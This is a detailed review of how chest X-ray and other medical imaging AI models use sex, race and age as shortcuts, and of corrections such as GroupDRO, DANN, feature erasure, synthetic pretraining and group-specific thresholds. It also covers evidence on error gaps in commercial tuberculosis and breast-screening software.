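A better test is to change how strongly a model encodes an attribute and see whether its errors change too. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) did this in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* by giving a network that detects disease a second output that predicts age. During training, the corrections sent back from the age output make the network encode age more strongly, or less strongly if their sign is reversed.

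The researchers trained 125 models to detect effusions in NIH images, using 25 correction strengths and five random seeds for each. To measure unfairness, they calculated how much the true-positive and false-positive rates changed with each year of age. They repeated the experiment after removing some training patients to strengthen or weaken the link between age and effusion.

| Training data | Age difference between patients with and without effusion | Correlation between age encoding and unfairness |
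|---|---|---|
| Balanced | About none | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.22 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.67 |

(The signs are reversed from the original, so that a positive number means that stronger encoding went with more unfairness.)

When age and disease were closely linked in the training data, models that encoded age more strongly were clearly less fair. Without that link, the strength of encoding made no detectable difference to fairness. Some models trained on balanced data encoded age about as well as some trained on biased data, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, so measuring the encoding alone could not have distinguished them. Yet their performance changed by 1.6% per decade of age after balanced training and by 47% after biased training.

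Brown and colleagues also tested race, using models that detect cardiomegaly in Black and white Stanford patients. Models that encoded race more strongly tended to have larger differences in error rates between the two groups, with a correlation of 0.47. Some models were fairer than the original and just as accurate. This is the most direct evidence that race information affects an X-ray model's errors, but it covers one label at one hospital. The fairness measure also combines missed disease with false alarms, so it doesn't show how much underdiagnosis changed.

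The test can also come out negative. A skin model encoded age strongly and detected acne much less reliably in older patients. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. Yet changing the encoding of age had no significant effect on the unfairness, and Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut was not the main cause. That conclusion is somewhat uncertain, because the correlation was 0.18, not much lower than the 0.22 that counted as evidence of a shortcut for effusions. They also say their method shows whether a shortcut is statistically present, not how much of a gap it causes.

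### Erasing sex, race and age from the features

Askari and Golnari measured the effect on underdiagnosis by taking features from two foundation models and erasing everything a linear classifier could use to recover sex, race or age, using a method called LEACE. They then trained new disease classifiers on the resulting features. The table gives the underdiagnosis gap on Stanford images in percentage points.

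| Groups compared | BiomedCLIP, before | BiomedCLIP, after | RAD-DINO, before | RAD-DINO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 and 60–80 | 16.7 | 5.4 | 13.6 | 10.1 |
| 40–60 and 60–80 | 8.6 | 3.5 | 6.9 | 5.1 |
| Black and white | 9.5 | 4.4 | 10.6 | 9.6 |

Erasing age shrank the gap for patients under 40 by two thirds with BiomedCLIP and by a quarter with RAD-DINO, so the models' use of features linked to age contributes to the gap. Using these features is not quite a shortcut, because age is a real risk factor and many signs of disease become more common with age. Erasing age probably removed some of those signs too, and the AUROC for disease fell by 0.01 to 0.02.

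The result for race is inconclusive. The gap halved with BiomedCLIP, but the confidence interval for the change included zero, and with RAD-DINO the gap hardly changed. The erasure was also incomplete, since a small neural network could still recover race from RAD-DINO's features afterward with an AUROC of 0.67, and sex with 0.99. The disease classifiers were small neural networks too, so they could have used the remaining information.

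RAD-DINO encodes sex almost perfectly, but the sex gap in missed disease was close to zero before and after the erasure. So a model can strongly encode an attribute with almost no gap in missed disease between groups.

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) erased one patient characteristic at a time from the features of six models on Boston images and measured how much AUROC fell across ten findings.

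| Characteristic | How well the features reveal it (AUROC) | Fall in AUROC for findings after erasing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

How much the models relied on a characteristic depended mostly on how closely it was linked to the findings in the hospital's patients, not on how strongly the features encoded it. Erasing race also barely changed the gap in AUROC between races, which went from 0.071 to 0.070.

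A shortcut can move many patients across the threshold with almost no effect on AUROC, so these results are weaker evidence about underdiagnosis than they seem. Suppose Black patients make up a fifth of the total and are sick as often as white patients, the AUROC within each group is 0.85, and a model raises the "No Finding" scores of all Black patients by a fifth of a standard deviation. If the model misses 19% of sick white patients, it will miss 25% of sick Black patients. Removing the shift would close the gap but change the overall AUROC by only about 0.001. The small fall that Kim and colleagues measured for race therefore doesn't rule out a shortcut large enough to matter in triage. They also left out the "No Finding" label.

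Changing the images instead of the features gives no clearer answer. Sutariya and Petersen processed the X-rays in three ways, and at Stanford only cropping reduced both how strongly the model encoded race and the average difference in disease AUROC between races. Blacking out everything outside the lungs reduced the encoding most, but the difference stayed at about 0.08. Evening out the contrast left the encoding unchanged, but the difference fell from 0.078 to 0.071. Some of these changes may be noise. Race was also hard to predict from the model trained on unprocessed images (an AUROC of 0.64 in Boston), perhaps because they used only frontal views and one image per patient. The processing may therefore have had little to remove.

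Lotfinia and colleagues pretrained some of their encoders on reports that named the patient's race, sex and age. With these encoders, the typical gap between races was 10.2 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. Most of the gap remained, at 9.2, when they left those terms out of the reports.

### When the link between group and disease reverses

A shortcut can reduce a model's errors at the source hospital and increase them at the target. Jabbour and colleagues point out that the effect at the target depends on whether the link between the attribute and the disease also holds there. Older adults are at greater risk of pneumonia nearly everywhere, so a model that uses age to predict the disease may do well at a new hospital. A link that comes from one hospital's referral pattern may not exist at another.

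Suppose the source hospital X-rays 1,000 women, of whom 200 are sick, and 1,000 men, of whom 800 are sick. A model that ignores sex misses 20% of sick patients and falsely flags 20% of healthy ones. A model that uses sex as a shortcut leans towards "healthy" for women and "sick" for men. It misses 30% of sick women and 10% of sick men, and falsely flags 10% of healthy women and 30% of healthy men. At the target hospital, the link between sex and disease is reversed, and 800 women and 200 men are sick.

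| Hospital | Model | Sick women missed | Sick men missed | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Ignores sex | 40 | 160 | 200 | 400 |
| Source | Uses sex | 60 | 80 | 140 | 280 |
| Target | Ignores sex | 160 | 40 | 200 | 400 |
| Target | Uses sex | 240 | 20 | 260 | 520 |

At the source hospital, the shortcut prevents 120 errors, so a developer who checks only overall accuracy would keep it. At the target hospital, it causes 120 extra errors, and the model misses the disease in 240 women.

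The shortcut harmed women even before the model moved, though. Its underdiagnosis rates are 30% for women and 10% for men at both hospitals, because these rates don't depend on how common the disease is. An audit of missed disease at the source hospital would have found this 20-point gap.

A model that uses sex as a shortcut can still show no error gap at the source hospital if something else cancels the effect. Suppose sick women there arrive with more advanced disease, so a model that ignored sex would miss 10% of them and 20% of sick men. A model that leaned towards calling women healthy could miss 20% of both, leaving no gap. If women at the target hospital arrive as early in their disease as men do, the same lean could raise their miss rate to 30%, 10 points above the men's. A Stanford model with no sex gap could develop one in Boston this way, but nobody has shown that this happened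 to the model that Yang and colleagues moved.

In *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging* (2024), researchers trained models on Stanford X-rays selected so that sex and pleural effusion were linked, then tested them on images with the same link, no link or the opposite link. Even a model trained to hide sex had an AUROC of 0.955 with the same link, 0.849 with no link and 0.674 with the opposite link. The ordinary model did worse than this one when the link was absent or reversed. Natural links between sex and disease are usually much weaker than the one in this experiment, so a real move between hospitals should reduce performance less.

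## Which corrections still work at a new hospital?

Developers can usually close an error gap at the hospital that supplied the training data, but nobody has found a correction that reliably keeps it closed at other hospitals. Choosing models whose features reveal little about a patient's sex, race or age has narrowed gaps on other hospitals' stored images, and so has pretraining on synthetic X-rays that show the same diseases in every sex and race. Separate decision thresholds for each group can equalise miss rates more directly, but each hospital has to set them using data from its own patients.

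### How each correction acts

Ordinary training minimises the average error over all images, so a group with few images has little influence on the model. Resampling draws images from small groups more often, until every group counts equally. GroupDRO, the standard method of group-robust training, gives extra weight to whichever group currently has the highest error. It looks for the model that minimises

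max over groups *g* of (average error in group *g*)

Adversarial training works on the model's features instead. In a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), a second small network learns to predict the patient's group from the disease model's features. Training reverses the sign of its corrections, as Brown and colleagues did to weaken the encoding of age. The disease model minimises

disease error − λ × group-prediction error

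where λ sets how strongly training suppresses the group. A variant called CDANN also gives the second network the diagnosis, so that it targets only the differences between groups among patients with the same diagnosis.

| Correction | What it changes | Needs sex, race or age | Needs data from the new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling, GroupDRO | The weight of each group in training | In training | No |
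| DANN, CDANN | The model's features | In training | No |
| Synthetic images | The training images | To train the image generator | No |
| Image distortion | The training or test images | No | No |
| Separate thresholds | The score that counts as a "yes" in each group | For every patient | Yes, to fit local patients |
| Local retraining | The whole model | To check the result | Yes |

### Closing the gap at the source

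Yang and colleagues (2024) found that the share of cases missed by ordinary cardiomegaly models in Boston differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. GroupDRO and DANN closed this gap while keeping AUROC similar. The same methods also worked for other findings and attributes.

The trade-off between fairness and calibration seen for sex also held among the "No Finding" models for age (correlation −0.85) and race (−0.64). Fairer models also had lower F1 scores.

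GroupDRO does not always help, even at the hospital where the model was trained. When Pham and Nguyen used it for rare findings in Boston, the model missed 89% of cases, compared with 86% after ordinary training. In the worst-off race group, it missed 98%, compared with 96%. Giving a group extra weight cannot help much when the model has only a handful of that group's cases to learn from.

### Choosing a model without seeing the new hospital

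A developer often has to choose among many candidate models without data from the hospitals that will use them. Yang and colleagues tested eight rules for making that choice using only data from Boston. They kept only models whose AUROC in Boston was within 5% of the best ordinary model's. For each rule, they measured the chosen model's gap on outside images and subtracted the smallest gap that any candidate achieved there. They averaged this difference over 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and attribute.

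Models chosen for having the smallest gap in Boston had larger gaps at other hospitals than models chosen because their features revealed the least about the patient's group. Among the models with the smallest Boston gap from each training method, those trained with domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) had the smallest gaps at the target hospitals on average.

The error gap measured at the source hospital can mislead for two reasons. Among dozens of candidate models, the smallest measured gap is partly due to chance, which does not carry over to a new hospital. A gap can also be small because two faults cancel out at the source hospital but not at the next one.

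The advantage of choosing by encoding is less certain than the published p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ suggests. A rank test on 42 results per rule could not produce a value that small. It appears to come from comparing 1,000 random resamples of those results, and drawing more resamples would shrink it further. The 42 combinations also share models and patients, and few of them concern race. The finding is a reasonable rule of thumb for developers, but it does not guarantee a small gap at any particular hospital.

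### Should a model be blind to sex?

If models that encode less do better, a developer might try to remove all trace of sex. In *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, Parikh and colleagues argue against this. They distinguish two goals:

- Overall invariance means that the features have the same distribution in women and men.
- Invariance within each diagnosis means that they have the same distribution in sick women and sick men, and in healthy women and healthy men.

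The proofs use the fact that the model computes its decision from the features alone, so if the features have the same distribution in two groups, the decisions do too. Overall invariance therefore makes the model flag the same share of women and men. Invariance within each diagnosis gives women and men equal miss rates and equal false-alarm rates, which is called equalized odds.

Flagging equal shares does harm when one sex is sick more often. Suppose 200 of 1,000 women and 400 of 1,000 men are sick, and the model flags 300 of each. At best, it flags 300 sick men and misses the other 100, while it flags all 200 sick women and 100 healthy ones. The underdiagnosis rate is 25% in men and zero in women. No model that flags equal shares can avoid this kind of error, because

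share of women misclassified + share of men misclassified ≥ difference in prevalence

In the example, both sides equal 20 points.

Invariance within each diagnosis should also hold when the disease becomes more or less common, just as a fixed model's miss rate stays the same. Overall invariance fails because the mix of sick and healthy patients in each group changes. But if women arrive with milder disease than men, forcing the two groups' features to match within each diagnosis hides a real difference in severity.

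The team tested both kinds of invariance on the Stanford images with half of the sick women removed. The table shows the strongest setting of each. "Features reveal sex" is the AUROC for predicting sex from the features. The last column shows how much the average error in predicted risk differed between the sexes.

| Finding | Model | Disease AUROC | Features reveal sex | Gap in share flagged | Gap in error rates | Gap in predicted risk |
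|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edema | Ordinary | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Edema | Overall invariance | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Edema | Invariance within diagnosis | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Cardiomegaly | Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Cardiomegaly | Overall invariance | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Cardiomegaly | Invariance within diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

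Overall invariance halved the gap in error rates for edema, from 0.10 to 0.05, although in theory it conflicts with equalized odds. The ordinary model started with a large gap, and prevalence differed by only about 10 points between the sexes (21% and 31%), so the correction removed more unfairness than it added. In census data where the outcome was 42 points more common in men, overall invariance raised the gap from 0.05 to 0.31.

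Correction worsened the model's calibration on the X-rays. After the strongest overall correction, the model overestimated the risk of edema in women by 7 points on average and underestimated it in men by 3. A half-strength correction left smaller gaps in error rates, 0.02 for edema and 0.01 for cardiomegaly. This is probably because a moderate correction cancels the model's tendency to classify women as healthy, while a strong one overshoots.

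### Do the two studies conflict?

The results of Yang and colleagues and Parikh and colleagues are compatible, because Yang's team chose the models that encoded the least demographic information, not models that encoded none. Parikh's team also tried DANN on Stanford images. It hardly hid sex, which a new classifier could still recover from the features with an AUROC of 0.95. Yet the gap in error rates was only 0.03 to 0.04, compared with 0.09 to 0.10 for the ordinary models in their main experiment. They suggest that earlier studies saw benefits because the methods in those studies had not removed demographic information completely.

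CDANN, the better method in theory, had larger gaps in these runs (0.07 to 0.08) than DANN. Since neither method achieved the invariance it is designed to produce, this result is not evidence against the theory. In a separate set of 51 trials on edema, the methods that made sex nearly impossible to predict from the features lowered the disease AUROC from 0.84 to between 0.75 and 0.83.

Yang's team suggest that removing demographic information may be key to fairness at new hospitals, while Parikh's team advise keeping as much of it as accurate and fair prediction requires. Parikh's team did not test a second hospital, and Yang's team did not test models that were fully invariant to demographic information, so neither study shows how much removal works best after a move. For developers today, moderately reducing how much demographic information a model encodes is easier to defend than removing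 it completely.

### Synthetic X-rays

A developer can also change the training data. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on about 68,000 Boston X-rays, with prompts that gave the patient's age, race, sex and report findings. For each report, they then requested images for every combination of two sexes and four race groups. Software checked whether each image matched the requested sex, race and age, and the team discarded the 9.4% of prompts whose images kept failing, which left 565,154 synthetic images.

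The synthetic patients have nearly the same mix of diseases across sexes and races, because the same report is used to generate images of every sex and race. A model pretrained on these images gets little chance to learn that one sex or race is usually healthier. The link between age and disease remains, because the prompts kept each patient's age to within five years.

The team pretrained a classifier on the synthetic images, fine-tuned it on 66,000 real Boston images and compared it with one trained only on those real images. Each gap in the table is the difference between the best and worst groups.

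| Test hospital | Groups | AUROC gap, real images only | AUROC gap, synthetic pretraining | Underdiagnosis gap, real images only | Underdiagnosis gap, synthetic pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston (source) | Sex and race | 0.149 | 0.149 | 26 points | 21 points |
| Boston (source) | Sex and age | 0.110 | 0.104 | 61 points | 52 points |
| Stanford | Sex and race | 0.051 | 0.038 | 12 points | 10 points |
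| Stanford | Sex and age | 0.114 | 0.085 | 43 points | 35 points |
| NIH | Sex and age | 0.210 | 0.168 | 35 points | 27 points |
| Spain | Sex and age | 0.295 | 0.315 | 60 points | 49 points |

At the three target hospitals, the AUROC gap shrank by 16.0% on average, although it grew in Spain. The underdiagnosis gap shrank everywhere, by about 20% on average at the target hospitals. Overall AUROC rose at every hospital, so the smaller gaps did not come from making the model worse for the best-off group. This is the strongest evidence so far that a correction can still work at several new hospitals.

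The correction leaves very large gaps. In Spain, the underdiagnosis rate still differed by 49 percentage points between the best and worst groups. At Stanford, the confidence intervals for the sex and race gaps before and after the correction overlap. An underdiagnosis gap can also shrink because a model clears fewer patients in every group, so a hospital would need to see each group's miss and false-alarm rates. The synthetic images take their disease labels from the Boston reports, so any bias in those labels could carry over too.

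### Distorted images and targeted data collection

Image augmentation makes demographic signs harder to learn by distorting the images. In *Drop the shortcuts* (2024), Wang, Kuo and colleagues rotated (by up to a quarter turn), sheared, shrank and warped 194,359 Boston X-rays. On the distorted images, the AUROC of networks trained to recognise race fell from 0.95 to 0.83 for Black patients, but the AUROC for recognising sex barely changed, from 0.992 to 0.986.

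The team then trained models to detect ten findings and compared the differences in error rate between groups.

| Groups | Ordinary training | Training on distorted images | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 5.5 points | 5.2 points | 5% |
| Age | 20.8 points | 17.9 points | 14% |
| Sex | 2.7 points | 2.1 points | 22% |

All the confidence intervals overlap heavily, and the figures come from held-out Boston patients, so they are weak evidence of how the method performs at a new hospital. Its main advantage is that it needs no demographic data. A hospital can even use it without retraining, by distorting the images it feeds to a finished model and averaging the scores. When Wang and colleagues did this, the race difference in error rate fell to 4.7 points, but the difference in precision, the share of flagged patients who have the finding, rose from 4.4 to 6.0 points.

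Collecting real images from the right patients can also improve the data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) introduces AEquity, a method for deciding whose images to collect. The researchers take a small sample, here 512 Black and 512 white patients, and train an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and reconstructs them. They estimate how many images the model needs for each group, and for both together, from how fast the autoencoder's error falls as the sample grows. If the combined sample is harder to learn than the separate groups, they collect more images from the group that needs more. Otherwise, they collect equal numbers from each.

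Following this advice up to 30,000 images reduced the difference in AUROC between Black and white patients by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the finding. The percentages hide very different outcomes:

- For edema, the AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.78 in white patients and from 0.72 to 0.79 in Black patients.
- For cardiomegaly, which had the 96.5% reduction, the groups started only 0.01 apart.
- For consolidation, the gap narrowed while the AUROC fell by 0.04 in both groups.

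AEquity's benefit was often small or absent with a larger network. The pneumothorax gap went from 0.074 to 0.070, and both groups did slightly worse. The researchers tested on held-out images from the same dataset, so AEquity may help a developer build a fairer source model, but there is no evidence yet that the improvement holds at a new hospital.

### The case for separate thresholds

If a model ranks patients equally well in two groups, the easiest correction is to give each group its own threshold. Lotfinia and colleagues did not test any correction, but they recommend that developers and hospitals examine each group's threshold before retraining a model.

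The Boston model that Glocker and colleagues audited wrongly labelled 25% of sick Black patients and 19% of sick white patients "No Finding". If the hospital raised the "No Finding" threshold for Black patients until the model missed 19% of the sick ones, a rough calculation that assumes bell-curve scores suggests that the model would correctly clear 74% of healthy Black patients, down from 80% and close to the 75% for white patients. The hospital would find six more of every 100 sick Black patients, but it would also have six more false alarms per 100 healthy ones.

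Thresholds set at the source hospital may not help at the next one. The Stanford model that Yang's team moved to Boston had almost no sex gap at Stanford, so separate thresholds for men and women set there would have been nearly identical and left the Boston gap in place. A hospital therefore has to set thresholds on its own labelled patients, but *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* describes such recalibration as rarely possible when a model moves between institutions.

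### The case against them

Groups that combine sex, race and age quickly become too small for setting separate thresholds. Two sexes, four race groups and four age bands require 32 thresholds for every label. To measure a miss rate of about 20% to within 3 points, a hospital needs roughly 680 sick patients in a group. Black women make up 2.6% of the Stanford images, and about 90% of those images have a disease or device label. A hospital with the same mix of patients would have to label about 29,000 X-rays to set one threshold for Black women, and more if some patients had several images.

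The hospital also needs to know each patient's race when it reads the X-ray. Race is often missing from the record, and a patient may belong to more than one of the listed groups or to none of them. Setting a threshold for each X-ray view avoids this problem.

The law may also restrict separate thresholds. The AEquity paper cites a rule that the US Department of Health and Human Services proposed under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which would bar covered health organisations from discriminating by race, sex or age through clinical algorithms. With separate thresholds for each race, two patients with the same score could get different decisions because of their race. The quoted wording does not settle whether that would be discrimination or a correction of it.

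Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object more generally to corrections that aim only for equality. A developer can equalise miss rates by making the model worse for the group it serves best, which they call levelling down. In the Boston example, a threshold that missed 25% of sick white patients would also close the gap, without helping any Black patients. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* notes that this may violate the medical duty to do no harm. It recommends raising the worst group's performance instead, but describes levelling down as an unsolved problem.

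Any method that minimises a gap, including GroupDRO, DANN and invariance within each diagnosis, risks levelling down, which means narrowing the gap by making the model worse for some patients. With separate thresholds, the hospital can at least see which group's threshold it moved and in which direction. A hospital can guard against levelling down by refusing any correction that raises any group's miss rate.

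A compromise is to keep one threshold for everyone but choose it to protect the worst-off group. The hospital then needs demographic data only while it sets the threshold. Pham and Nguyen did this for rare findings, while requiring a minimum share of flags to be correct. The table shows the trade-off in Boston.

| Threshold rule | Rare findings missed | Rare-finding flags per 100 X-rays |
|---|---|---|
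| Maximise F1 | 87% | 6.4 |
| Protect the worst group, at least 10% of flags right | 81% | 7.1 |
| Protect the worst group, at least 5% of flags right | 74% | 19.3 |

The 10% rule found more cases with almost no extra work, while the 5% rule tripled the number of flags. In the Vietnamese collection, the 5% rule raised flags from 4.9 to 38.9 per 100 X-rays. The team set and tested the thresholds within each collection, so these results do not show how the thresholds perform when a model moves to another hospital.

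### Retraining on local data

A hospital can retrain the model on its own images using GroupDRO or DANN, which have closed gaps at the hospitals that supplied the training images. Retraining without such a correction may not be enough, since the 2021 models had underdiagnosis gaps even at the hospitals whose images they were trained on. The new model can also learn from local labels to miss what the local doctors missed.

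Few hospitals have hundreds of thousands of labelled X-rays, but they may not need them. After pretraining a model on synthetic images, Moroianu and colleagues needed fewer than 10,000 real ones to match the AUROC of a model trained on all 66,000. Those real images came from Boston, as did the images used to train the image generator. Nobody has shown that a few thousand images from a different hospital would close that hospital's underdiagnosis gap.

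## Have such gaps been found in tools hospitals use, and who checks?

Researchers have found error gaps in some commercial imaging tools and none in others, but they have rarely measured how often a tool misses disease while it is guiding care. The clearest gap is in tuberculosis software, which in several studies missed the disease more often in women than in men. Large tests of breast-screening software have found no clear gap between ethnic groups. General chest X-ray products are the closest to the research models that show underdiagnosis gaps, but there is much less evidence about their errors by sex or race.

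### General chest X-ray software

Miró Catalina, Vidal-Alaball and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world testing of an artificial intelligence algorithm*, tested the commercial product ChestEye on 278 patients at a primary care centre in Catalonia. They compared its findings with the report the radiologist wrote without the software's help. Averaged over conditions, the software found 48% of cases and correctly ruled out 98% of absent conditions. It found 4 of 10 pleural effusions.

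The software reported no abnormality in 203 patients, compared with 144 for the radiologist. It therefore wrongly reported no abnormality in at least 59 (44%) of the 134 patients who had one, partly because some of them had conditions it was not built to detect.

The study gives no results by sex or race. In one published image, the software marked breast tissue as a consolidation and the nipples as two nodules. It flagged nodules in 37 patients, and the radiologist's reports confirmed none of them. If such false alarms are more common in women, they could hide an underdiagnosis gap, because a woman whose disease the software missed would not count as underdiagnosed if it also flagged a false nodule. The sample was too small to settle whether a gap exists. If the 134 patients with an abnormality were split evenly between the sexes, a statistical test could reliably detect only a gap of about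 24 percentage points or more.

Hospitals that run their own checks also have too few patients to compare small groups. Frimley Health, an English hospital trust, checked a product called qXR on 522 patients, 64 of whom had an abnormal X-ray. According to *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device*, 17 of the patients with known ethnicity were Asian. If abnormal X-rays were as common in that group as overall, about two of the 17 had one. In *Doctor's Orders*, Schweikhard, Kosanke and colleagues (2024) tested a commercial product on 477 patients at their German hospital, where two radiologists found disease in 167. That was enough to choose a threshold for the hospital as a whole, but not to compare small groups.

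### Tuberculosis software

Researchers have tested tuberculosis software more thoroughly, because many countries with high rates of the disease have few radiologists. The software gives each chest X-ray a score, and people who score above a threshold get a sputum test. The software misses people with tuberculosis who score below the threshold.

*Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a review of this software, cites a study in which the product CAD4TB found 98% of cases in men and 88% in women. Crowder, Thangakunam and colleagues (2024) tested 1,392 people with a cough in five countries for *Diagnostic Accuracy of Tuberculosis Screening Tests in a Prospective Multinational Cohort*. CAD4TB combined with a blood test, with the same cut-offs for everyone, found 94.2% of cases in men and 81.4% in women. Some of that gap may come from the blood test.

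*A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison* (Worodria, Castro and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison, tested seven products on 3,901 people with a cough in seven countries. According to Chen and colleagues, a common threshold in that study led to more missed cases in women and more false alarms in men. *Evaluating InferVision's Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) algorithm for Tuberculosis (TB) screening, Lusaka, Zambia* tested another product and also found more false alarms in men.

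More misses and fewer false alarms in the same group suggest a misplaced threshold, as with race in the Boston X-rays. Two results support this explanation:

- Worodria and colleagues found that differences between groups narrowed when they set thresholds for each population. The exceptions were people with HIV, people aged 50 or older and people who had had tuberculosis before.
- Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues (2024), in *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*, tested 12 products on 774 South Africans and found no significant difference in AUROC between men and women.

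The second result is weak evidence that there is no difference. Only 118 women and 140 men in the sample had tuberculosis. If a product finds about 80% of cases, a sample of that size can reliably reveal only gaps of about 14 percentage points or more between the shares found in women and men. Qin and colleagues also had no ethnicity data for the analysis.

Their study also shows that a threshold can perform much worse in a different population. At a threshold score of 50, the same version of CAD4TB had 90% sensitivity in an earlier evaluation but would have had only 64% in the South African sample.

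Separate thresholds do not necessarily protect the group with more missed disease. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025) studied a screening programme in Uganda that used qXR. To make the best use of a limited number of sputum tests, the researchers set the threshold for each sex and age group at the score where about 2% of people would test positive. This raised the share of cases found from 75.0% to 76.9% for the same number of false alarms.

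| Group | Threshold for a sputum test |
|---|---|
| Everyone, shared threshold | 0.65 |
| Men aged 15–39 | 0.47 |
| Men aged 40 and over | 0.53 |
| Women aged 15–39 | 0.52 |
| Women aged 40 and over | 0.89 |

The separate thresholds are lower than the shared one for every group except older women. A woman of 50 with tuberculosis and a score of 0.75 would get a sputum test under the shared threshold, but not under the separate ones. With the separate thresholds, the programme would find more cases overall but miss more older women with tuberculosis. To equalise miss rates, a programme has to set its thresholds by miss rate, and it may need more tests.

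### Breast-screening software

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's mammography software on stored images from 115,973 women at five UK screening services. Some of the researchers were Google staff. The software found 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, and the team saw no notable differences by age, ethnicity, deprivation or breast density.

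Even a study this large provides little evidence about small groups. It included 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity, and about 20 of them would have had cancer at the study's overall rate. The software found a share of the cancers in this group that was 4.8 percentage points lower than the human reader's, a difference of about one woman. The confidence interval ran from 16 points lower to no difference.

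Oberije, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, tested another commercial system on 306,839 stored mammograms from three UK centres. Some of the researchers worked for the companies behind the system. The study simulated a workflow in which the software replaces the second human reader when it agrees with the first. Cancer detection fell slightly in both white women (from 9.9 to 9.6 per 1,000) and all other women (from 8.0 to 7.9). Both decreases were within the limit the team had set for calling the workflow no worse than two human readers.

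Both studies mainly tested whether the software does worse than human readers in each group. Software can pass that test and still miss more cancers in one group than in another, if human readers do the same. Oberije and colleagues also had ethnicity data from only one centre and combined Black, Asian and mixed-ethnicity women into one group, so the average could hide a gap for Black women.

One commercial AI product for reading mammograms had different false alarm rates by race. Nguyen, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Patient Characteristics Impact Performance of AI Algorithm*, ran it on scans that doctors had judged free of cancer. Diagnostic Imaging's *Study of Mammography AI Software Notes 50 Percent Higher Likelihood* reports that the sample included 4,855 women and that a false alarm was 50% more likely in Black women. Since none of the women had cancer, the study could not measure missed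 cancers.

### A live test that nobody acted on

Kelly and colleagues also installed Google's software at 12 screening sites in London, where it read 9,266 new mammograms without affecting anyone's care. For this live test in 2023, the team used a threshold set on images from 2016. In roughly the first two weeks, the software flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The team then raised the threshold, and the software's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

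Differences between imaging machines are a possible explanation. In the stored images, the software flagged 10.9% of women imaged on a newer machine and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one by the same manufacturer. If a clinic that mostly serves one ethnic group gets a new machine, a difference like this could create a gap between groups.

The silent test revealed excess alarms quickly because every flagged woman counts towards the alarm rate. Missed cancers are much rarer, and human readers found only 73 cancers in the whole live test, far too few to compare miss rates between ethnic groups.

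### Patients who never get a diagnosis

A hospital can count a missed patient only if someone later discovers the disease. When Kelly and colleagues counted cancers that doctors found up to 39 months after the screening, the software had found 54.1% of them in the stored mammograms. When they counted only cancers that the screening itself detected, the software had found 91.3%. Some of the later cancers may not have been visible at the time, but the comparison shows how much a miss rate depends on the search for missed disease.

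If one group gets less follow-up care, its miss rate can look too low. Suppose a model misses more patients in group B, but fewer of those patients are ever diagnosed. The undiagnosed cases would not be counted as misses.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients the model misses | 200 | 250 |
| Missed patients who get a diagnosis later | 100 | 50 |
| True underdiagnosis rate | 20% | 25% |
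| Underdiagnosis rate in the hospital's records | 11% | 6% |

An audit based on the records would conclude that the model serves group B better.

The Ugandan programme is one of the few examples of software being used to decide who got a test, but it could not count all the cases the software missed. Of the 52,835 people screened, 43,886 scored below 0.1, and staff did not ask them for sputum. Sung and colleagues therefore had to assume how many of them had tuberculosis. At the manufacturer's recommended threshold, the software found 79.1% of cases if 0.1% of the untested people had tuberculosis, and 65.6% if 0.3% did.

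The sex gap is even less certain. The programme confirmed tuberculosis in 289 men and 93 women. If 0.1% of the low scorers also had the disease, there were about 44 more cases. If 33 of these were in men and 11 in women, a threshold of 0.1 would have missed about 10% of cases in each sex. If they were split evenly, it would have missed 7% in men and 19% in women. This rough calculation leaves out people with higher scores who gave no sample, but it shows that the records are consistent with either no gap or a gap of 12 percentage points.

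Re-reading a random sample of the X-rays a model cleared can solve much of this problem. Suppose a model reads X-rays of 10,000 women and clears 4,000 of them. Doctors find disease in 1,600 of the women it flags. Radiologists then re-read a random 400 of the cleared X-rays and find disease in 40, which suggests that the model missed about 400 women. The estimated underdiagnosis rate is 400 out of 2,000, or 20%. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 15% to 24%.

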